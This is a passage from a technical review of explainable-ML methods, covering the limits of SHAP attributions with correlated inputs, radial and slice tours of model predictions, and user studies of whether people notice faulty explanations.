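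*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* offers a more general defense, criticizing "explainability perfectionism". It accepts complaints such as the lack of a definition of a perfect attribution, but mostly as guidance for future research. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to abandon SHAP altogether, but not to Bilodeau and colleagues, who object to a particular inference that people make from SHAP values. They suggest stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the misclassified Gentoo, this would take a handful of predictions at different body masses, compared with 3,094 for the attribution and 10,000 for the prediction grid.

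*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs are strongly correlated, and this applies to small models too. To see the core of the proof, suppose two networks fit the penguins equally well, but one relies more on body mass and the other on flipper length. A ranking that is faithful to each network has to change when the analyst switches networks, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same is unfaithful to one of them. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two inputs unranked, which makes it incomplete.

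*Neural networks and deep learning* warns that refitting the network without fixing the random seed produces surprisingly different results. The SHAP values and the boundary in the tour both describe a single fit, so another fit might not support the finding that flippers hardly matter. Refitting the network with several seeds would show how much these results depend on chance.

### Penguins that could not exist

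Because Cook and Laa drew the four measurements independently, their simulated birds include some with both the lowest mass in the data (2,700 grams) and the longest flippers (231 millimeters), a combination no real penguin has. Most of the simulated birds have unlikely combinations of measurements. If the measurements within each species are roughly normal, the regions that hold 95 percent of each species fill at most about an eighth of the box the simulated birds come from.

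Wickham and colleagues anticipated this problem. They define the data space as the region where reliable inference is possible. This region is usually a box around the data, but they note that it may be only a small part of the box when the variables are highly dependent. By that definition, a box is the wrong shape for the data space of the penguin data.

The same objection applies to marginal Shapley values, which also require predictions for birds that could not exist. It applies more strongly to the grid, where a bird may have four unrelated measurements. Each artificial bird in the Kernel SHAP calculation combines measurements from two real penguins, which preserves some of the correlation. An analyst who rejects marginal values for this reason can't consistently use such a grid to check them. The grid is a fair test for someone who accepts both, because both describe the whole fitted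 function, including regions with no data.

How much the impossible birds mislead the viewer depends on the model. If the network is linear before softmax, the boundary between Adelie and Gentoo is a single flat surface. It has the same tilt among real and impossible birds, so the extra points only make it easier to see. With ReLU units, the boundary may bend, and one of its pieces could lie entirely where there are no real penguins. In a more flexible network, most of the boundary on the screen could lie in such regions.

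Günther and colleagues consider functions of two inputs that are constant on each cell of a regular grid and have an average prediction of zero. Marginal SHAP values are informative for these functions if the data fill the whole square, but completely uninformative in the extreme case where the two inputs are always equal and all the data lie on the diagonal. In that case, the function can be changed away from the diagonal to produce the required SHAP values without changing the prediction for any possible observation. The functions are equally simple in both settings, so the loss of information comes from the dependence between the inputs.

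Keeping only the simulated birds that resemble real ones, for example by drawing them from each species' own averages and correlations, would bring back the difficulty with the observed data. Realistic Adelies and Gentoos form two clouds with few points between them, and many projections separate the clouds cleanly, including the one on flipper length alone, so the display would no longer show which measurement the network uses. To distinguish the effects of flipper length and body mass, an analyst needs birds in which the two vary independently, and many of those birds are unrealistic when both measurements cover their full range.

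## Models with many inputs

The penguin network has only four inputs and a flat or nearly flat boundary, which makes it an easy case for a tour of simulated points. A curved boundary may not appear as a sharp line in any projection, because points from both sides of it overlap on the screen. A slice, which shows only the points close to a chosen projection plane, can reveal such a boundary, but slices quickly become sparse as the number of inputs grows.

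### Slices of a forest and a linear model

In their paper on manual controls, Laa and colleagues fitted a random forest and a linear discriminant analysis, which separates the species with flat boundaries, to the penguins' four measurements. They made a dense prediction grid for each model and rotated the forest's grid by hand until a clear block pattern appeared. In that view the real penguins formed three distinct clusters, but the boundaries between the predicted species were blurred for both models because of the directions that the view left out.

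To compute a slice, the analyst chooses a center $c$ and two lists of weights, $a_1$ and $a_2$, that define the projection plane. The distance of a point $x$ from the plane through $c$ is the length of what remains after subtracting the part that the projection shows:

$$v(x) = \bigl\lVert (x-c) - [(x-c)\cdot a_1]\,a_1 - [(x-c)\cdot a_2]\,a_2 \bigr\rVert .$$

The slice contains the points for which $v(x)$ is less than the thickness $h$. For example, if the view shows the first two of four inputs and $c$ is zero, the point (1.2, −0.4, 0.3, 0.2) is at a distance of $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.36$, so it belongs to a slice of thickness 0.5. The point (1.2, −0.4, 0.9, 0.2) is at a distance of 0.92, so it doesn't belong. A projection would draw both points in the same place, even if the model assigned them to different species.

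Laa and colleagues used a thickness of 0.5 standard deviations, but their first slice still showed some overlap between Gentoos and Chinstraps. The view didn't include bill depth, so birds within the slice could still differ enough in it to change the prediction. When they rotated bill depth into the view, most of the overlap disappeared. Analysts therefore still need to find a suitable plane, even with a thin slice.

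In the clearer slice, the two models have similar boundaries between Adelies and Chinstraps but different ones between Chinstraps and Gentoos. Linear discriminant analysis puts the second boundary about halfway between the species' averages. The forest puts it close to the Chinstraps, which Laa and colleagues think could cause unnecessary errors on new birds.

They then moved the center of the original slice to a bill depth 1.5 standard deviations below average. The real birds there are nearly all Gentoos, and linear discriminant analysis predicts mostly Gentoos, but the forest predicts all three species. The researchers conclude that the models make very different predictions in the empty space around the data. Marginal Shapley values use predictions from such regions, so the two models could have different attributions for a bird that both classify correctly.

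### Why the slice should pass near the observation

Moving the slice shifts a flat boundary's line on the screen but doesn't tilt it. When the boundary is curved, moving the slice can change which inputs appear to matter. Suppose a model outputs "yes" when $x_1 > x_2x_3$, and the view shows $x_1$ and $x_2$. In a thin slice at $x_3 = 0$, the boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = 0$, so $x_2$ seems irrelevant. At $x_3 = 2$ the boundary is $x_1 = 2x_2$, and at $x_3 = -2$ it slopes the other way.

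The model classifies the observation (1, 1, 2) as "no", because 1 is less than 2. In the slice through zero, this observation would appear on the "yes" side. To explain the model's prediction, an analyst needs a slice through the observation itself. A projection of all the points would only show the different lines blurred together.

Laa, Cook and Valencia (2019), in *A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data*, compare slices with projections for models of wine data. In a model with three inputs, a slice revealed a spherical boundary that the projection hid. In a model with five, the boundary looked almost straight in the projection, but the slice showed that it curves near the center. They also note that slices away from the center usually contain fewer points. If the points fill a ball evenly, a thin slice halfway to the edge has about a quarter fewer points than one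 through the middle. Real data usually thin out much faster, which makes it harder to explain unusual observations.

### How quickly a slice empties

Laa and colleagues also give a formula for the expected number of points in a slice through the center, if $N$ points fill a ball in $p$ dimensions evenly. With $t$ for the slice's thickness divided by the ball's radius, it is

$$N_S = \tfrac12\,N\,t^{\,p-2}\,\bigl[\,p-(p-2)\,t^2\,\bigr].$$

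With 10,000 points, four inputs and a thickness of one fifth of the radius, this is 5,000 × 0.04 × 3.92 = 784. Each additional input cuts the count to roughly a quarter:

| Number of inputs | Expected points in the slice |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2,960 |
| 4 | 784 |
| 5 | 195 |
| 6 | 47 |
| 8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.12 |

For the ten measurements in the chocolate data, a slice this thin would usually be empty. To get 784 points in it, the analyst would need about 63 million simulated chocolates and a prediction for each. Getting 784 points from a sample of 10,000 would require a slice with a thickness of 62 percent of the radius, which is too thick for its points to count as close to the plane. The default rule proposed by Laa, Cook and Valencia, which keeps the share of points roughly constant, gives a thickness of 46 percent of the radius for five inputs and 75 percent for ten.

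These counts apply to points that already exist. An analyst who can run the model can instead place new points exactly on the plane through the observation, so the slice has no thickness. A grid of 100 by 100 points takes 10,000 predictions whether the model has four inputs or 784. Each new view requires new predictions, so a radial tour of 21 frames would take 210,000. Many of the points may also be unrealistic, as in any grid that ignores correlation.

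Choosing the plane is then the harder problem. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, but 784 inputs form 306,936, and most planes combine more than two inputs. In *Hole or Grain?*, Laa, Cook and colleagues (2020) automate the search by looking for planes where the points inside the slice are distributed differently from those outside it. In a physics model with seven parameters, the search found a slice with a complicated boundary between possible and impossible particle masses, but the plane combined all seven parameters, which made the result hard to interpret. For data with very many dimensions, they recommend reducing the number of dimensions first.

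### One pixel among 784

*Neural networks and deep learning* applies tours to a network that recognizes clothing in Fashion-MNIST, a set of grayscale pictures with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. The network has one hidden layer of 128 units and ten outputs for classes such as shirts, sneakers and bags. This gives it 101,770 parameters, compared with 19 in the penguin network.

The chapter doesn't start a radial tour from SHAP values here. It calls such explanations "not so interesting" because people rarely care what a single pixel contributed. The plot would also hardly change during the tour if all 784 pixels contributed equally. Each would have a weight of 1/28, or about 0.036, and removing one would enlarge the other weights by less than a tenth of a percent. Trying every pixel in turn would take about three quarters of an hour and produce nearly identical animations.

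A larger weight wouldn't help much if neighboring pixels are correlated. Suppose that a model averages a 3 × 3 patch whose nine pixels all have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. If the tour removes one pixel, the projection still has a correlation of 0.999 with the prediction. If it removes eight, the correlation is still 0.95. For independent pixels, these figures would be 0.94 and 0.33. Each pixel in the patch would therefore look dispensable in the tour, even though the model uses only these nine pixels.

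### Components, hidden units and groups of pixels

The chapter instead reduces the pictures to their first five principal components and runs a grand tour of them. Principal components are uncorrelated, so when the tour removes one, the others can't substitute for it the way neighboring pixels can substitute for each other. If the inputs are normally distributed, the components are also independent, so marginal and conditional Shapley values are equal.

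The agreement comes with a loss of information about which input the model uses. In the constructed example with two inputs correlated at 0.9, the components are the inputs' sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. At (2, 2) the difference is zero, so the sum gets all the credit for the prediction of 2, whether the model is $f = x_1$, $f = x_2$ or the average of the two. The attribution is correct in every case, but it can't distinguish the three models.

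Keeping only the first few components can also discard information the model uses. The components are ranked by how much the pictures vary along them, which may have little to do with the predictions. In the same example, the difference between the inputs accounts for only 5 percent of the total variance. A model that returns $x_1 - x_2$ depends only on this difference, so a tour limited to the first component would show no relationship with its predictions.

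A radial tour of hidden units can show part of the model's actual computation, which a tour of pixels can't do for a nonlinear network. Each class's score before softmax is a weighted sum of the activations, the values that the 128 hidden units pass on. To compare two classes, an analyst can subtract one set of output weights from the other and use the result as a projection. Each picture's position then equals the difference between its two scores, apart from a constant and the scale. Removing a hidden unit from this projection has the same effect on the ordering of the pictures as deleting its connections to the two outputs.

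For this to work, the analyst has to start from the weights, because contributions again wouldn't match the slopes. The hidden units may also be correlated. They have no obvious meaning, and the tour doesn't show which parts of the image activate them.

*Neural networks and deep learning* tours the first five principal components of the activations, without the output weights. The classes form tighter clusters there than in the original pictures, and bags are clearly separate from shoes. Yet the chapter's table of test results shows the network labeling 730 of 1,000 bags as sneakers. Separate clusters in a hidden layer don't guarantee separate predictions, since the output weights determine the boundaries between predicted classes. But the table may also be wrong, because it shows only 3,763 of 10,000 pictures classified correctly, although the chapter describes the model as good.

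Grouping pixels keeps each input tied to a part of the picture. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, divides a picture into patches called super-pixels and grays out some of them to see how the prediction changes. A group can have a visible effect even when a single pixel doesn't, which is also why it helped to treat the two fat columns in the chocolate data as one.

Super-pixels don't suit a tour, however, because a tour needs inputs that mean the same thing for every observation. The computer draws super-pixels separately for each picture, so a patch that covers the sleeve of one shirt has no counterpart in a picture of a shoe. Fixed blocks of 4 × 4 pixels would provide 49 inputs with a consistent meaning, such as each block's average brightness, but they would cut across sleeves and straps and lose the detail inside each block.

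### Tours of outputs and hidden layers

Tours have worked better with neural networks when there were few axes and each had a clear meaning. In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) followed three image classifiers through 99 rounds of training. They toured the ten output probabilities, so each axis stood for a class. In the network for handwritten digits, the 1s moved almost suddenly to their own corner after round 14, and the 7s did the same after round 21.

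The nonlinear methods t-SNE and UMAP, which are designed to keep similar points together, made this hard to see because all the points moved between rounds. In a fixed linear projection, a point moves only if the network's output for it changes.

Li and colleagues also let the user drag the axes, much as in a manual tour. With Fashion-MNIST, this showed that the points for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots lie along the edges of a triangle, so the network mostly confuses two of these classes at a time. The points for pullovers, coats and shirts fill the inside of their triangle, so the network confuses all three at once. These findings describe the network's predictions but don't explain which parts of a picture led to them. Li and colleagues mention wide layers and branching architectures as obstacles for larger models.

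*Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (Hoyt and Owen, 2021) examines larger networks, including one with 177 layers that correctly classifies 9,205 of the 10,000 Fashion-MNIST test pictures. A hidden layer in such a network has far too many units for a tour to cover all possible views, so Hoyt and Owen chose, for each class, the direction along which its activations vary most, and moved the tour between pairs of these directions. These planned tours were easier to interpret than random ones, even when the random views used the same ten directions.

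In a network for color photographs, Hoyt and Owen found that trucks scored positively along the direction for cars at layer 30 but negatively by layer 46. The layers in between had pushed the two similar classes apart. Hoyt and Owen also used t-SNE to show that the clothing network initially separates two kinds of bags and later merges them, because its training doesn't require it to keep them apart. An analyst who looked only at the last layer would miss the early separation. *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (Li and Scheidegger, 2021) also compares layers of real-world image networks, using aligned nonlinear views.

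Computers can now draw far more points than an analyst could inspect one by one. *dtour* runs smoothly with five million points on a laptop and remains usable with 20 million. One example moves among several nonlinear views of 70,000 Fashion-MNIST pictures. In one view, 96 pictures of short trousers formed a tight cluster, but they were spread out in another view, so the cluster was an artifact of the method.

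Another example shows three million titles and abstracts of scientific papers, which four language models had converted into lists of numbers. One model put about 1,200 papers in a compact cluster, while the other three scattered them. About 84 percent of the papers in the cluster were about physics education, but the model seems to have grouped them by writing style rather than topic. The frames between the four views have no meaning themselves and only help the viewer follow the points, whereas each frame of a radial tour is a valid projection. These examples show that tours can handle many observations and the output of language models, but the examples don't involve attributions.

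### Drawing other explanations among the data

Other kinds of explanation may be easier to check visually than a list of SHAP values. In *Visual Explanations of the Explainers*, Wanniarachchi, Cook and colleagues draw four kinds of explanation on top of a model's predictions. They show SHAP values as arrows parallel to the axes. They show a counterfactual (a similar, plausible observation with a different prediction) as a second point, and an anchor (a set of conditions under which the prediction almost always stays the same) as a box. For LIME, they show the simulated points around the observation and the simple model fitted to them.

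The arrows have the same weakness as the attribution projection. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ at (2, −2), signed arrows would point right and down, but moving equally far in both directions wouldn't change the prediction. Wanniarachchi and colleagues warn that the arrows don't necessarily push the observation anywhere. A counterfactual is more definite, because one run of the model is enough to check whether the prediction differs at the counterfactual point. If it does, there must be a boundary somewhere between that point and the observation.

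Their example uses a random forest of ten trees with two inputs. All four methods identified the same input as most important for only one of six observations. This count is provisional because the draft doesn't yet explain how the most important input was derived from counterfactuals and anchors.

With more inputs, the drawings would need projections again. *Web solutions to bring the user closer to simplified XAI explanations*, a thesis chapter, describes an application that uses them. Its main view is a tour of the data, and clicking on an observation displays its explanation there. The application computes the explanations in advance to avoid delays. A counterfactual that changes only two or three inputs could remain readable in such a view, but a box in ten dimensions probably wouldn't, because its projection also covers many points outside the box.

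*MOUNTAINEER* (Solunke, Guardieiro and colleagues, 2024) groups observations with similar predictions and similar attributions into the nodes of a graph, instead of projecting the explanations, and connects nodes that share observations. If one attribution method puts observations in a single node and another splits them up, the analyst can look up their data and attributions. This works with more inputs than a tour does, but it shows only where methods disagree, not which of them is right.

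*Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (2023) tests attribution methods numerically before displaying their results. The software changes the inputs and scores each method by how the model responds. It then projects the attributions for the analyst to explore, and any that fail the test can be left out.

### Large networks and language models

Nobody seems to have published a case of using a radial tour to check attributions for a large neural network. A search of preprints up to late 2026 for radial tours combined with attributions found no examples. The search didn't cover work on language models separately, so there may be an example there.

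With a language model, an attribution over the words of one prompt doesn't define a direction along which other prompts could be placed, because the fifth word of one prompt has no particular relation to the fifth word of another. The housing data and images don't have this problem, since lot area means the same thing in every row and a pixel at least has a fixed position. Hidden activations do provide common axes, but the tour would then explain the prediction in terms of those activations and not the words.

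Recent work on attributions for larger models relies on scores instead. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) evaluates attributions for image networks with a deletion test, which removes pixels in order of their attributed importance and records how the prediction changes. One version sets pixels to zero in 50 steps for each of 767 images. Unlike the standard radial tour, the test runs the model, and it combines the effects of many pixels. But an image with blacked-out patches may be unlike anything in the training data, so the patches themselves could cause a large change in the prediction.

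*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) measures how well a linear explanation matches the model. The explanation uses a few nonzero weights $w$, chosen so that $w \cdot x$ equals the prediction at the observation $x$. Its score is the average squared difference from the model's output at other points. SHAP values used as weights generally don't reproduce the prediction at $x$. At (2, −2), for example, the weighted sum was 8 and the prediction was 0. The score is a single number however many inputs the model has, but it depends on which points are averaged, so the analyst again has to choose between realistic points and independent ones.

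## An experiment on what people read from a radial tour

In *A Study on a User-Controlled Radial Tour for Variable Importance*, Spyrison, Cook and Marriott (2023) ran the first experiment on how well people read a radial tour. They compared it with the grand tour and with static plots of principal components, and the radial tour performed best. However, the participants judged clusters in simulated data and never saw a model or an attribution.

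### Finding the variables that separate two clusters

The researchers recruited 108 people with at least an undergraduate degree through Prolific, a crowdsourcing site. Few were familiar with any of the displays. They saw scatterplots with the clusters in different colors, and had to tick every variable that contributed more than average to the separation between the green circles and the orange triangles. They had 60 seconds, but half the answers took 21 seconds or less.

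With principal components, participants chose which two of the first four to plot. They could watch the grand tour, a 15-second animation along a fixed random path, up to four times. In the radial tour, they picked a variable and watched its weight rise to the maximum, fall to zero and return to its starting value. The tour started from a view that spread the variables' axes evenly over a half circle, so it favored none of them.

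Each participant used all three displays, with two timed trials on each, for 648 trials in total. The data had either four variables and three clusters or six variables and four clusters. The clusters were similar ellipses, ellipses pointing in different directions, or banana-shaped. The separation between the two target clusters was entirely along one variable, or was split unequally or equally between that variable and a noise variable. Each participant saw each display with only one of these three locations of the separation, so the results for each combination of display and location come from 36 people and 72 trials.

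The experiment can't show whether stronger correlation makes a radial tour harder to read, because it didn't test correlation separately from the clusters' shape. According to the thesis version, *A Study on the Benefit of a User-Controlled Radial Tour*, the variables that carried the clusters had a correlation of 0.9 or −0.9, depending on the shape. The shapes also always appeared in the same order, from easy to hard, so their effects can't be separated from the effects of practice.

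The score depends on each variable's share of the distance between the two cluster averages. With $p$ variables, and $\bar x_{j1}$ and $\bar x_{j2}$ for the clusters' averages on variable $j$, it is

$$A = \sum_{j \text{ ticked}} \mathrm{sign}(w_j)\,w_j^2, \qquad w_j = \frac{|\bar x_{j1} - \bar x_{j2}|}{\sum_k |\bar x_{k1} - \bar x_{k2}|} - \frac{1}{p}.$$

If one of four variables carries the whole separation, ticking it earns 0.75² = 0.56, and each wrong tick costs 0.25² = 0.06.

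### How large the gain was

Spyrison and colleagues analyzed the scores with a mixed model, which estimates the effect of each display while allowing for differences between participants and between simulated datasets. When one variable accounted for the separation, the radial tour raised the score by 0.14 over principal components (standard error 0.04, 95 percent interval about 0.07 to 0.21). The grand tour raised it by 0.06, also over principal components and with the same standard error, so that difference could be due to chance. The radial tour's advantage over the grand tour is less certain than its advantage over principal components, because the gap of 0.08 between the tours is only about twice its likely standard error.

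The first three rows of this table show the average scores that the model's estimates imply. The last two rows apply the scoring formula to ideal data, in which the clusters differ only along the intended direction:

| | One variable | Unequal split | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Grand tour | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Radial tour | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
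| Only the correct variables ticked | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Every variable ticked | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The radial tour's advantage over principal components almost disappeared with the unequal split. The researchers didn't expect this, and suggest that the starting view gave too little weight to the variable with the smaller share. The scoring may also be responsible. Splitting the separation cuts the best possible score to about a third, so scores can differ much less between displays. Chance differences between the simulated clusters would lower the best possible scores further, but the maximum would still be much lower for the unequal split.

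More seriously, the last row shows that when one variable accounted for the separation, a person who ticked every box without looking would probably have outscored the average user of the radial tour. The scores can rank the displays, but they don't measure how many people read a display correctly. A display could also gain points just by leading people to tick more boxes. Anyone could check this by counting the ticks in the public response files.

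The thesis calls the increase in accuracy large. It is large compared with the effects of cluster shape and number of variables, but the choice of display alone explains only 1.8 percent of the variation in scores, less than differences between participants explain.

The radial tour's effect on speed is uncertain. In the model of response times in the thesis's *Supplementary material*, people took an estimated 17 percent longer with the radial tour than with principal components when one variable accounted for the separation, but the 95 percent interval runs from 7 percent faster to 48 percent slower. People were about 21 percent faster with the grand tour than with principal components. Of the 84 people who completed a survey, most preferred the radial tour.

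### From clusters to attributions

The thesis chapter on attributions, *Exploring Local Explanations of Nonlinear Models Using the Radial tour*, opens with this result and concludes that analysts can be more confident in the radial tour for analyzing "variable-level attribution". But in the experiment, "attribution" means a variable's share of the distance between two clusters, which anyone can calculate from the data, whereas the attributions in the cheem viewer describe a fitted model. The constructed model with two correlated inputs showed that an analyst can read the projected data perfectly and still miss a false attribution.

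Participants began from a neutral view, whereas an analyst who uses cheem begins from the attribution being checked. If that attribution gives an input the wrong sign, the tour can't correct it.

Strong correlation makes even the question about clusters ambiguous. Suppose two clusters differ by two standard deviations on $x_1$ but not on $x_2$, and the variables have a correlation of 0.9 within each cluster. In the projection $x_1 - 0.9x_2$, the clusters are $2/\sqrt{1-0.9^2}$, or about 4.6, standard deviations apart. A participant who found this wider gap and ticked both variables would have read the plot correctly, but the scoring formula would deduct points for $x_2$ because the clusters have the same average on it. Some answers scored as errors in the experiment may therefore have been reasonable.

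The experiment supports using the radial tour to find which variables separate visible groups, as in the flea beetle example. It provides no evidence about whether people can tell a true attribution from a false one.

### Whether people notice faulty explanations

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, came closer to testing this. They showed 200 people with university degrees a series of wiggly curves, each of which a simulated AI had classified by a peak or a valley at one location. A heatmap, drawn to look like a feature attribution, highlighted the part of the curve that supposedly determined the classification. Participants practiced on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more without it. For each of four groups, the highlighted region covered a different share of the correct location:

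| Overlap with the correct location | Decisions predicted correctly | Participants who named the correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70 percent overlap than at full overlap, with a 95 percent interval from 7.0 to 22.2. At 85 percent overlap it was 6.6 points lower than at full overlap, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with a perfect heatmap, fewer than half of the participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions.

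People's opinions of the explanations changed less than their performance. In the group with perfect heatmaps, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40 percent in the group with 70 percent overlap and 37 percent in the group with 55 percent overlap. Apparently, many people with a faulty explanation didn't realize how little they had learned from it, although Baer and colleagues didn't ask them directly whether the heatmap was wrong.

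Errors caused by correlation may be even harder to notice. People who relied on the misplaced heatmaps predicted badly because the heatmaps highlighted a part of the curve that did not affect the decision. But an input that is falsely credited because it is correlated with another does help predict the output, so people could rely on it and be right most of the time, until someone changed that input without changing the other.

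A faulty explanation can also be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which 1,150 participants learned to predict an image classifier's decisions, some with the help of highlighted images. Those who saw uninformative highlights did worse than those who saw none.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* provides the most direct comparison of marginal and conditional Shapley values. Its 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, each with one of eight versions of Shapley values or no explanation. No version reliably improved their decisions. Compared with no explanation, the odds of a correct decision were 0.76 times as high with marginal values and 0.99 times as high with conditional values, but both intervals include 1. Conditional values did raise the odds of reporting higher confidence by 58 percent, while marginal values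 raised them by 11 percent, an increase that could be chance. However, participants were judging the cases rather than the explanations.

Showing people more material about a model can make them less critical of its predictions. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people a model that predicted failure in the bar exam for every Black man and success for everyone else. One group saw only a candidate's profile, the prediction and a few words about the model's origin. Another also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw histograms and similar candidates as well. All of this material was accurate but irrelevant to how the model worked. The group with the most material agreed with 83 percent of the predictions, compared with 70 percent in the other two groups. Nobody fully identified what the model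 based its predictions on. The cheem viewer also surrounds an attribution with several accurate plots, so it could have a similar effect.

For this reason, users' satisfaction is weak evidence that a display works. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found that people were about equally satisfied with useful explanations and empty ones, although the useful ones led to better scores on puzzles. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) tested a display that shows SHAP and LIME attributions side by side. All three experts who tried it agreed it would help them avoid trusting a model too much. The test used a real weather dataset with no known correct attribution, so nobody could check whether they were right.

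### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment in which people use a radial tour to judge whether an attribution is true. Such an experiment could combine the known answers of Baer and colleagues' study with the displays discussed here. Each participant would see a simple model's predictions and an attribution for one observation. They would then answer a question with a definite answer, such as whether the prediction would change if only $x_2$ changed, and decide whether to accept the attribution.

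A suitable model is $f = x_1 + x_3$, where $x_2$ is correlated with $x_1$ but unused, and $x_3$ is independent of both. With mean-zero inputs, the true attribution at (2, 2, 2) is (2, 0, 2). A false one could be (1.1, 0.9, 2), the conditional attribution when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9. The experiment should use the same false attribution at every level of correlation, so that the error stays the same size and only the data change. The third input is necessary because a tour can't remove the only input with a nonzero weight. Without $x_3$, the true attribution would have only one such input, and people could identify it from the tour's failure to remove that input.

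If the inputs have equal variances, the projection for the false attribution has these correlations with the model's prediction:

| Correlation of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Start | $x_2$ removed | $x_1$ removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

With uncorrelated inputs, removing $x_2$ strengthens the relationship, so the tour correctly suggests that $x_2$ doesn't belong. At a correlation of 0.9, removing $x_2$ weakens the relationship slightly, so a person who follows the reading rule would accept the false attribution. On a prediction grid that varies the inputs independently, the result in the first row would hold at every level of correlation. The experiment would show whether people notice differences this small and whether the grid helps them as much as these numbers suggest.

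One group would see a bar chart, a second a tour of the observed data, and a third a tour of a prediction grid. The bar chart contains no evidence about whether the attribution is true, so the first group's results would show how well people do by guessing. Since the grid provides more information about the model than the observed data, a fourth group should see a simple curve of the prediction as $x_2$ changes. If this group did as well as the one with the grid, the grid's benefit would come from running the model and not from the animation.

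A static display of observed cases would also be worth including. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) plots the average prediction against one input, first for all cases and then only for those that resemble the chosen case on other inputs. For the earlier model $f = x_1$ with a correlation of 0.9, the curve for $x_2$ has a slope of 0.9 across all cases. Among the 5 percent of cases with $x_1$ closest to 2, the slope falls to about 0.2. Observed data can therefore reveal this error if the display holds $x_1$ nearly constant, which a projection doesn't do.

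The false attributions should include other kinds of error, such as the attribution of a different observation. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used this kind of placebo for written explanations in *Quality Without Usefulness*, but their judges were language models. Exact calculations would keep random error out of the attributions. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) lists for future research the separate question of whether such instability is large enough to change people's decisions.

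True attributions have to be part of the test too, especially those that look wrong in a tour, such as (2, −2) for $f = x_1 + x_2$. Otherwise, a display that made people suspicious of everything would seem to work. A standard measure that allows for this is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of false attributions that people reject, $F$ is the share of true ones they reject, and $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Rejecting 80 percent of the false attributions and 70 percent of the true ones gives a $d'$ of 0.32. Rejecting 60 and 20 percent gives 1.09, although people catch fewer errors.

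Baer and colleagues suggest varying separately whether the AI is right and whether the explanation is right. In this experiment, some models would use an input that is irrelevant to the real outcome, and the attribution would correctly show that they use it. Participants who reject such an attribution may be objecting to the model, so the experiment should ask about the model and the attribution in separate questions.

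The participants should be people who analyze data, with some training on the display, and the software should record how many variables they try before they decide. Baer and colleagues planned their study for a standard deviation of 17.3 percentage points in accuracy between participants, and observed values from 12.5 to 23.7. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two displays, the experiment would need a manageable sample of about 47 people per display at the planned value and 88 at the highest observed value. Testing whether a display's advantage changes with correlation could require more people.
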